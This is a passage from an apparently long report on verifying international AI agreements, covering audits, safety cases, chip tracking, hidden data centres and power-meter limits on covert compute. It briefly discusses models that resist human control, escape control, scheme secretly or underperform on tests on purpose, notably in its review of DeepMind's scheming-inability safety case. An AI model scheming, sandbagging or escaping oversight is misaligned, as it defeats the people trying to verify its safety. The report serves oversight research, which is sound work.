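- Unintended behaviour, in which a system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, from permanently deleting important files to resisting human control.
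- Failures of information security, such as the theft or sabotage of model weights.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every incident in which a frontier system had done very significant harm. This check is useful, but past incidents can't show whether the list covers disasters that have not happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Existing rules cover the list unevenly. According to the paper, California's and New York's laws on frontier AI cover information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour partly, and the social harms not at all. The European Union's code of practice covers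 the social harms partly and everything else fully.

In each category, the standards come from the company's written policies, the law and good practice in the industry. Whoever writes a standard still has to judge in advance how much risk is acceptable, and the auditors can then check whether the company has met that standard.

The evidence comes from the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. In the earlier example, the company says its model is useless to anyone trying to build a biological weapon. Auditors would have to check which model customers use, how managers approved its release, and whether an unrestricted copy exists elsewhere. They would also have to confirm that outsiders can't reach the servers that store the weights, and that no single employee can switch off the filters.

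Evidence from one area should affect how much auditors trust evidence from the others. For example, a company that can't account for its own computing may not know what its staff are running, or it may be trying to mislead the auditors.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

Auditors can be correct about everything they examined and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it.

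Auditors may examine the wrong model. A developer has many models at once, including unfinished versions, research models for its staff, previews for business partners and versions adapted for particular customers. The auditors might find that the public chatbot is well controlled, while nobody tests an internal coding assistant that has permission to change the company's systems.

The configuration may also change after the test. If auditors test a model that can only write text, and a month later the company lets it browse the web and run programs, their results no longer describe the product. A company can also route requests to a different model for some users, or only at certain times of day.

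Safe parts can combine into something unsafe. A model might refuse to write a program that steals passwords, yet help with each piece in a separate conversation, because each looks harmless on its own. Auditors can also overestimate risk by assessing a model apart from the system it runs in. A model with a tendency to deceive may pose little risk if that system restricts and checks everything it does.

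The last error is to inspect the wrong security boundary. A company might protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the servers that store the model's weights poorly guarded. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of these safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to thieves.

A company can lead auditors into these errors by accident, but a dishonest one can also do it deliberately, for example by offering its best-behaved model for testing or changing the settings after the inspectors leave.

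### Joining the claims into a safety case

Engineers in other industries already use safety cases to argue from many small facts to one large conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the format in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers now use it for cars, healthcare and tall buildings.

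*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides such a case into claims, arguments, warrants, defeaters and evidence. In the biological weapons example, the main claim might be that outsiders cannot get serious help from the company's models. An argument could split this claim by route, covering people who use the public service, steal the weights or bribe an employee. A warrant states what that step depends on, here that no fourth route exists. The evidence would include test results and access logs. A defeater is anything that could undo a claim, such as a customer's ability to retrain the model until it stops refusing.

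Some types of evidence are more useful to a rival government than others. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several types, including tests of behaviour, comparisons between systems, expert judgement and explanations of how a model works inside. A suspicious government could repeat a test, but it has little reason to accept the judgement of the other side's experts.

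The same problem affects the arguments developers are likely to make for the safety of their systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists four, drawing on earlier work. A developer can argue that its system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do great harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Inspectors can at least test the system's abilities and controls. Relying on AI advisers would require one government to trust the other side's AI.

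Google DeepMind has published a "not capable enough" safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could do severe harm only if it had both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert. It then cited tests to show that Gemini was not good enough at either.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the case for about a day a week over three months. They praised its clear structure but found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not specify whether this meant a few research teams or all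 of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had listed ways in which its argument might fail but did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the ability to scheme in real use.

They also disputed the premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, though nobody had hidden anything. Their other example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of their billion-dollar threshold. But the CrowdStrike case by itself seems enough to damage the premise. It suggests that an AI system with access to important software might only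 need to go unnoticed until somebody accepts one harmful change.

The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. Some of their criticism may therefore be harsh, but a treaty inspector would have to apply at least that standard.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that, under a treaty, an international body could approve or reject each safety case, and that inspectors could check that the developer followed the approved one. A developer might be tempted to depart from it because the promised monitoring is expensive, or because the case covers only one use of the model and another would be more profitable. Inspectors could detect such departures, but compliance would mean that the risk was low only if the approved case was sound.

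### From an agreement to the facts it depends on

Governments do not need a complete safety case for every kind of agreement. Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families: transferring knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources for a shared project, preparing for emergencies, and regulating how AI is developed and used.

States can already verify pooling, because members of a joint institution can usually see what happens to their contributions. They can also verify transfers, provided the giver can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse what it gets. Harack and colleagues think that states could not yet verify a joint system for detecting and responding to emergencies in data centres, but that five years of serious work might change this. An audit to treaty standard would mostly serve agreements that set rules, which could cover how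 developers make models, how the models behave, or how developers control them.

For rules on large-scale computing, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the verifier's task into four subgoals. The verifier has to confirm that:

- the declared work took place as stated;
- the declared work has the properties that the rules require;
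- the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, are large enough to break the rules.

The subgoals follow the distinction in nuclear verification between a correct declaration and a complete one, and Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework. Each subgoal addresses a different way to cheat. A company could invent a training record. It could describe its training data truthfully and hope nobody notices the forbidden biological sequences in it. It could also run a secret job in a data centre that inspectors know about, or build a secret data centre.

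A cheat needs only one of these methods to work. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a false record, a 90 per cent chance of catching forbidden properties or a secret job in a known data centre, and a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A sensible cheat would build the hidden data centre, so the overall chance of detecting the violation is about 30 per cent. The nuclear example was more favourable to inspectors because the state had to get past three checks in a row. Money spent on catching more false records would be largely wasted until inspectors get better at finding hidden data centres.

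A narrower agreement needs less verification. If one country promises only to give another access to a particular model, the verifier has to confirm that this model produced the answers, and can ignore hidden data centres. But a promise that no company in a country has done something requires the verifier to meet all four subgoals.

Several methods can serve each subgoal. Shih and colleagues group them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. Visits and staff interviews fit under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and monitoring equipment in data centres under infrastructure. Combining them makes sense because they have different weaknesses. For example, an employee can lie to an interviewer, but the lie does not change the reading on a power meter.

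### One rule from start to finish

A treaty rule might bar companies from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until it has passed agreed tests. Negotiators would first have to define the rule's terms. "Deploy" should probably include use by the company's own staff, since a model can do dangerous research or escape control even if it has no customers. "Trained" should include reinforcement learning and all the training of any earlier model that the company built on. Otherwise a company could avoid the tests by training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, renaming it, and training it with another 9 × 10²⁵.

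The rule then implies at least seven claims.

| Claim | RAND subgoal | Evidence inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| The company has declared every large group of chips it owns or rents | No hidden data centres | Chip sales records, satellite images, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers |
| The declared chips had no time left for another run above the limit | Known data centres accounted for | Job records matched against the chips' capacity and power use |
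| Each declared training run took place as stated | Declared work happened | Training code and data, hashes of weights saved during the run, re-execution of samples |
| The company has counted all the training behind each model | Declared work happened | Records linking each model to the earlier models it came from |
| The finished model passed the agreed tests | Required properties | The test software, the full results, and access to check for deliberate underperformance |
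| The deployed model is the one that passed, with the same filters and tools | Declared work happened; required properties | Hashes of the weights in use, attestation, deployment settings |
| Nobody put the model to work before it passed | Known data centres accounted for; required properties | Time-stamped records of use, release approvals, staff interviews |

The size of the company affects how precise this evidence must be. Suppose it has 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so inspectors have to account for about 84 per cent of the total to rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations.

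A cheat could also do half of the run in a known data centre and half in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this, for example by halving the threshold in each search. Inspectors would then have to account for 92 per cent of the known chips' work. At a company with a million such chips, the figure would be 99.6 per cent, and measurement errors could easily exceed the remaining 0.4 per cent. Inspectors who can verify a limit at a small developer may therefore need a much more exact method to verify it at a large one.

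The ban on early use has an exception for testing, because testers have to run the model. Staff could do ordinary work with the model and record it as testing. Negotiators would therefore have to limit the computing allowed for tests, and inspectors would have to look at a sample of what the model had actually done.

### Obeying the rules and still being dangerous

If all seven claims are true, the company has obeyed the rule, but Baker and colleagues accept that this is not the same as being safe. Even if inspectors could prove that a developer had trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, and that the model scored below a set level on a test of dangerous capabilities, somebody would still have to show that staying within those limits prevents the harm the treaty covers. Training size is an especially weak guide to danger.

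The computing needed for a dangerous model could fall even faster if AI systems take over the research that makes algorithms more efficient. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination. According to IFP, an American think tank, they also claimed that the companies were close to fully automating this research. If they are right, a training limit could soon be out of date.

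Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is another way to avoid the limit. A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes six operations per weight per token, where tokens are the word fragments a model reads. A model with 10¹² weights trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the limit. A model with 10¹⁰ weights trained on 10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × 10²³. Training this small model on a further 10¹⁰ tokens of the large model's answers adds a thousandth to its total, which remains under 1 per cent of the limit.

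Training a small model on a larger model's outputs can make it much more capable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples made with its much larger R1. One with 32 billion weights solved about 73 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without the examples, solved 47 per cent.

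A company can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing during use. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a hundred attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer. With 300 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The weights and the total computing used in training stay the same. Harack and colleagues note that such methods may make computing during use much more important than it used to be.

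Better rules can solve part of the problem. They can use training size to determine which models need testing, and test results to determine whether a model is too dangerous to release. They could also cover a small model if its developer trained it on the answers of a covered one. Testers could use as many attempts as a determined user would, and test again when the company gives the model more computing power or new tools. Rules can also require filters and checks while a model is in use. The RAND framework covers use as well as training, so a company that ran thousands of chips for months to get more out of a small model would still have to declare it. These changes don't cover a developer who discovers a much more efficient method, or one who buys a large model's answers from another company and hides where they came from.

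A treaty could instead respond to what models can do, whatever their size. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. This would avoid relying on size, which is a weak guide to danger, but someone would have to test small models too, and there are far more of them. Scher and Thiergart say an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case. They focused on training limits because the science of AI safety was too undeveloped for them to say much about how to verify safety cases.

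Another possibility is to slow the gains in efficiency. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of training. Baker and colleagues mention limits on chip production and perhaps on expensive experiments with algorithms, though they call slowing progress this way costly. Limits on research into algorithms would also be hard to verify, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips. Harack and colleagues expect that governing algorithms would mean controlling the people who work on them, which they consider probably infeasible.

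Baker and colleagues' main reply is that no treaty is likely to permanently prevent a given ability from spreading, so verification should focus on the most advanced systems, where new abilities usually appear first. Governments could use the time before those abilities spread to prepare defences. How much that time helps depends on the defence. A few months might be enough to repair vulnerable software before many people have a model that can attack it, but probably not to prepare for a new biological weapon.

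The objection therefore defeats a treaty with a fixed training limit, but not one whose members can revise the rules as quickly as the technology changes. Even a treaty that can be revised would leave out small-scale work. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they admit that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run on a smaller scale. If developers could build dangerous systems with little computing, Scher and Thiergart would rely instead on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and they don't know how well these would work.

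## Finding computing power that has not been declared

How hard it is to find a hidden data centre depends on the size of the job its owner wants to finish. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and in a training run it might reach 40 per cent of that. Each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. The table gives the smallest site that could finish a job in the time available.

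| Size of the job | To finish in 90 days | To finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 chips, 45 megawatts | 7,900 chips, 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 chips, 450 kilowatts | 80 chips, 110 kilowatts |
| 10²² operations | 4 chips, 6 kilowatts | 1 chip, 1.4 kilowatts |

Breaking a limit of 10²⁶ operations would take an industrial building with a large power supply, while ten servers in a room could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power needed in each case will fall as companies replace their equipment.

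### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors could start with the chips and look for the building later. Because they can count chips one by one, they could keep a national account much like the one the IAEA keeps for nuclear material:

missing chips = made + imported − exported − scrapped − found

If the answer is zero and the records are honest, no hidden site exists, and nobody needs to search for one.

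Inspectors would hardly ever be able to account for every chip. If a country had a million H100-class chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Most of the missing chips would probably be broken ones that were thrown away or old ones that were resold, but inspectors could not assume so. They could require owners to hand in every dead chip from now on. For chips sold before the accounting began, they would have to reconstruct the history from factory and customs records. The IAEA did something similar in South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Even with the government's full cooperation, inspectors spent about two years going through old operating records to check how much enriched uranium the country had made. They found no sign that it was hiding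 any.

Sales records also show only who bought a chip. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, was involved in smuggling Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An inspector who read only the invoices would conclude that Megaspeed still had the chips, whether or not any had been smuggled.

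*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for dealing with smuggling. In the version that has attracted most attention, a trusted computer at a known place (a landmark server) sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 100 × *t* kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would need a round trip of at least 26 milliseconds.

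A slow reply can come from a distant chip or a slow network, so the test can confirm that a chip is near a server but can't show that it is far away. Regulators would therefore need servers reasonably close to every approved site. The result is also reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. A chip that stops answering could be broken, switched off or stolen, so somebody has to go and look. Even a perfect location check wouldn't show what the chip is computing.

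### American chip-tracking law in December 2026

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to use checks of this kind. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), and lawmakers then tried to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in November that the Speaker of the House saw a growing consensus for limits. The negotiated text of the defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). On 9 December the bill was not yet law, but The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within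 days.

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, offered a version in June that shows what such a law might do. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that leaves the country or changes hands abroad. The mechanism could be a timed exchange with a landmark server, periodic on-site audits, regular statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or another method the department trusts. The department may also keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Negotiators may have changed these terms between June and December.

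A register like this would be useful to treaty inspectors, but Huizenga designed it only to show whether a chip has gone to China or another forbidden destination. It exempts every chip inside the United States, where a Chinese inspector would most want to look. It would also omit chips that Chinese firms make and install at home. Chips that American companies have already exported are covered only if they move or change owners again. The department could not demand physical changes to the hardware, and it could waive the rules if it decided that they were harming American competitiveness and that other export powers had failed. For a treaty, each government would have to register the chips on its own territory and let the other check the entries.

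*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors learned to insist on short notice for this reason. The June amendment kept the wording, but it does not forbid surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could still order them. Rehman also complains that the first deadline has lengthened from 180 days in the 2025 bill to a year, and that improved mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the law passes. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, partly because its records could help to verify a treaty later.

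In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements for chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has an interest in that account, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. However, Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers monitor their chips across different data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, so tracking probably works for customers who want their chips tracked. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, which is closer to what a treaty inspector needs to know.

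The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, a former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld. A company can do undeclared work on chips it rents from somebody else, and licensing could help inspectors by creating a record of who was renting what.

### Satellites, electricity and intelligence

Chip records can't reveal a site whose chips were never recorded, so inspectors also need ways to find the building. Commercial satellites can photograph objects about 30 centimetres across. A large, purpose-built data centre has rows of cooling units and backup generators, a substation and new power lines, and it takes many months to build. Somebody already looking in the area would be unlikely to miss a 45-megawatt site under construction. But 320 chips would fit in one room of an ordinary office building without any change visible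 to a satellite.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat. The thermal cameras on the American Landsat satellites take one measurement for each square of ground about 100 metres on a side. The midday sun delivers about 10 megawatts to a square that size, so the heat from an 11-megawatt data centre is roughly equal to it and should be noticeable on a cold night. A 450-kilowatt site gives off less than a twentieth as much heat and would be easy to confuse with a warm roof. Some commercial thermal cameras can distinguish single buildings, but bakeries and steelworks are hot too, so an analyst would need other evidence to tell them from data centres.

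Electricity records can reveal smaller sites. Eleven megawatts would supply about 9,000 American homes, and a utility can identify every customer that uses that much. Data centres often use power steadily day and night, unlike offices or shops. Inspectors could ask for a list of every customer above one megawatt and find out what each one does. At 450 kilowatts, about the demand of two supermarkets, the list would be far too long to check every customer on it. In many countries the state under inspection also owns the utility that keeps the records, so a foreign inspector would have to compare them with something the state can't edit, such as satellite images of the power lines.

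National intelligence agencies may find sites of any size, but nobody can count on them to find one by a given date. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Their agencies had found the plant before it was running, although it would use far less electricity than a 45-megawatt data centre. A year later North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, about 2,000 centrifuges in a building at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. Intelligence agencies had suspected that North Korea was enriching uranium, but the size and modernity of the plant surprised Hecker.

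The sizes below are rough estimates based on these figures. They assume that the hidden site belongs to a government or company that does not want inspectors to find it.

| Method | Smallest site it could plausibly reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | A few chips if the records are complete; about 10,000 if 1 per cent of a million are missing | Old sales, scrapped chips, false paperwork |
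| Registers with location checks | One registered chip | Unregistered chips; no information about the work |
| Satellite photographs | Tens of megawatts, or tens of thousands of chips | Smaller sites look like other buildings |
| Thermal images | About 10 megawatts, or 7,000 chips | Other industries are hot too |
| Electricity records | About 1 megawatt, or 700 chips | The inspected state may control the data |
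| National intelligence | Any size | Depends on luck; the evidence may be too secret to share |

Combining methods considerably improves the chance of finding a hidden site. If three methods each have a 30 per cent chance of finding it, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The methods are partly independent, because falsifying an invoice, for example, does not reduce the heat coming from a site's roof. But they all become less useful if the site is small enough, and for a site of a few hundred chips, chip records and intelligence are the only methods in the table that still apply.

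### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal to use these methods together comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much more intelligent than humans until somebody knows how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of an example treaty. The United States and China would sit on the executive council that governs the treaty, and other countries would join over time.

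The treaty would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low enough that the treaty would forbid training DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) again. Scher and colleagues chose cautious numbers because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Members could change the numbers later.

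Enforcement would begin with a search for existing chips. Intelligence agencies and police forces in the member countries would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports from owners, open-source research, power monitoring, challenge inspections and tips from whistleblowers. The members would then gather the chips in monitored facilities. They would track new chips from the factory so that nobody could smuggle them out of the system. At the monitored sites, inspectors would first establish whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The United States and China could also each run their own checks, since neither would want to depend on a shared agency that the other might influence.

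If consolidation required every large group of chips to be in a monitored building, a large group found anywhere else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had been computing. The INF Treaty's total ban had the same advantage.

The low limits make undeclared computing power harder to find. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. That argument is good when the limit is near 10²⁶ operations, but 80 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. In a country with a million chips, the register would have to list more than 99.99 per cent of them to leave fewer than 80 unaccounted for.

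By Nitze's test of military significance, missing such a run might be acceptable at first. A model trained slightly above the limit would have had less training than R1, which anyone can already download. A secret project would need to be far above the limit to threaten the treaty's purpose, and its size would make it easier to find. But as algorithms improve, the small runs that inspectors are likely to miss would gradually become significant. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow this down.

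Scher and colleagues also accept that their verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the treaty, and that there is no political will for it. They argue for preparing the treaty anyway, partly because undeclared chips will be harder to find later, when there are more chips in more places and the supply chain may no longer depend on a few manufacturers.

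### Spare capacity in known data centres

Even if inspectors found every building, a company could still do secret work in a data centre it has declared. To detect this, inspectors first have to know how many chips are inside. They can count the chips during a visit and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register. They can also check the power supply, since a site with a 140-megawatt connection can't run many more than 100,000 H100-class chips at full power.

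The harder task is to find out how much computation the chips have done. The chips' own counters record this, but the inspected party controls the chips and might falsify the readings. Baker and colleagues therefore suggested sensors physically separate from the chips, such as a meter on the power cable. Every operation uses some energy, so the total energy used puts an upper limit on the amount of computation. Inspectors could add meters to existing data centres and protect them with seals, and a meter reveals very little about the company's secrets.

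In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) were the first to work out how tightly a power meter reading limits hidden work, and they measured this limit on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. They assume that the meter is perfect and that inspectors can confirm by other means, such as re-execution, that the declared work took place. They then ask how much hidden work could have run alongside it without making the meter reading look wrong.

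The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on how many binary digits the chip uses for each number, on the numbers themselves, on how far the data has to travel inside the chip, and on the chip's voltage. A meter shows the total energy for the period, which is the sum of three parts:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

Overhead is the energy a chip uses when it is on but not calculating. An inspector can object only if total energy use is higher than the declared work could explain, assuming the highest possible overhead and energy per operation. If both were actually as low as possible, the difference between the two cases could have powered hidden operations without the inspector knowing. Dividing that difference by the lowest possible energy per hidden operation gives the largest number of hidden operations consistent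 with the reading.

Time sets a second limit, because a chip that is busy with declared work has less time for anything else. The hidden work must satisfy both limits, so the most that inspectors can't rule out, as a fraction of the chip's declared capacity, is the smaller of these two numbers:

energy limit = *h*(*r*_hi − *r*_lo)/*r*_cov + *E*/(*r*_cov *C*_max)

capacity limit = *g*(1 − *h*)

The next table defines the symbols and gives their values for the A100, assuming inspectors know that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

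| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Declared work as a fraction of *C*_max | Between 0 and 1 |
| *r*_hi | Highest energy that a declared operation might need | 2.19 picojoules |
| *r*_lo | Lowest energy that a declared operation might need | 1.10 picojoules |
| *r*_cov | Lowest energy that a hidden operation might need | 0.51 picojoules |
| *E* | Highest possible overhead energy minus lowest | 41.2 watts × length of the period |
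| *C*_max | Most operations the chip could do in the period, in the number format of the declared work | 312 trillion per second × length of the period |
| *g* | Top speed for hidden operations divided by top speed for declared ones | 2 |

The value of *g* is 2 because an A100 can do up to 624 trillion operations per second with 8-bit whole numbers, twice its top speed with 16-bit numbers. Hidden work is measured relative to what the chip could have done in the declared format, so it can exceed 1 if the chip uses a simpler format, in which it can do more operations.

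With these values, (*r*_hi − *r*_lo)/*r*_cov is about 2.14. The overhead term is 41.2 divided by 0.51 × 312, or about 0.26, since the length of the period cancels out. The energy limit is 2.14*h* + 0.26. It rises as the company declares more work, because the total energy used by that work becomes more uncertain. The capacity limit is 2(1 − *h*), which falls as *h* rises. The two limits meet when *h* is 0.42, where both equal 1.16. Inspectors with only a power meter and knowledge of the declared number format therefore can't exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the declared capacity.

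That bound probably overstates what anyone could do. It combines the most unfavourable value of every quantity, and Kimpson and colleagues do not show that a chip could reach them all at once. It also uses Nvidia's published top speeds. With the speeds they measured, *g* is 1.25 and the bound falls to 0.91. If inspectors could be sure that the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, as training usually does, it would be 0.66.

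To find out how much work could be hidden in practice, the researchers tested actual schedules of work on another A100. One schedule passed the energy test while hiding work equal to 0.41 of declared capacity. The true worst case for the A100 is therefore between 0.41 and the bound of 1.16. Even the lower figure is too high for an inspector to treat a normal meter reading as a sign of compliance.

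An ordinary company would be close to the worst point. A training run that reaches 40 per cent of the chips' top speed has an *h* of about 0.4. For much of the other 60 per cent, the chips are waiting for data or for each other. A company could not easily use all of it for something else, but an inspector can't tell from the meter how much of it stayed idle.

### Adding other checks to the power meter

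Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how far the bound would fall if inspectors knew more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it. The last column gives the time a site would need to perform 10²⁶ hidden operations if the hidden work reached the bound. These times are extrapolated from measurements on single A100s to a site with 100,000 H100-class chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

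| What the inspectors know | Bound on hidden work, as a fraction of declared capacity | Time for 10²⁶ hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | About 10 days |
| Also the chips' clock speed, where the data was held, and the energy the declared work uses when inspectors run it again | 0.34 | About 34 days |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested parts of a language model | 0.071 | About 160 days |
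| Also that the chips were in use throughout, which narrows the range of overhead | 0.059 | About 200 days |

At the 0.41 that the team demonstrated, the same site would need about 28 days. It would perform 0.41 × 100,000 × 10¹⁵, or 4.1 × 10¹⁹, hidden operations per second, and would reach 10²⁶ operations in 2.4 million seconds. The hidden operations in the test used 8-bit numbers, and Kimpson and colleagues do not think that anyone could train a frontier model from scratch that way. A secret training run may therefore take longer than 28 days. Developers often run finished models with 8-bit numbers, so the figure is more relevant to a rule that limits use.

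The fall from 1.16 to 0.059 depends on several conditions that inspectors can't yet meet. Running the declared work again narrows the range of possible energy use only if inspectors know how fast the chips' clocks ran the first time. They might learn this from signed reports from the chips, a rule that fixes the clock speed, or an external sensor, but none of these is ready for use. Without one, the bound stays at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the inspectors' own chips use almost the same energy per operation as the company's. Kimpson and colleagues found that four A100s agreed to within 2 or 3 per cent, but they had no measurements for different models of chip. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules instead of the 0.05 they assumed, the bound would be about 0.54.

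The third row contributes the largest remaining improvement and rests on the weakest evidence. The original figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation came from calculations on zeros, which achieve nothing useful. When the team measured two pieces of a real language model, they used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same unexplained energy would power about a fifth as many operations. It is reasonable to assume that useful work takes more energy than multiplying zeros. But two examples can't show that all useful computation takes at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, and Kimpson and colleagues do not say that it does.

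Estimates for a real site would be more uncertain than those for single chips. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter, whereas a meter on a building's power cable would also include losses in the power supplies and the electricity for cooling. A company can also divide its work among thousands of chips in many ways, and the researchers offer no formula for a whole facility. They could not vary the chip's clock speed, so the true range of energy use may be wider than the one they measured. The H100 may also behave better or worse than the A100.

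If the A100 figures held for H100-class chips, a power meter would be less useful at larger sites. Inspectors with only a meter and the declared number format could rule out 10²⁶ hidden operations over a year at sites of up to about 2,700 chips. With every condition in the table met, the limit would be about 54,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips would need a bound of 0.032 or lower. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a trusted sensor for the overhead could bring the bound to 0.030, which would barely be enough for a site of that size. The largest AI companies have far more than 100,000 chips.

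Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, each of these sites would have to be a hundred times smaller, with 27 and about 540 chips respectively. A power meter could therefore do little to enforce that limit by measuring the amount of work. It might still help show whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, which is mainly what MIRI's inspectors would want to know. The repeated steps of training may make power use rise and fall in a regular pattern. Kimpson and colleagues used only the total energy and left the study of this pattern for later work.

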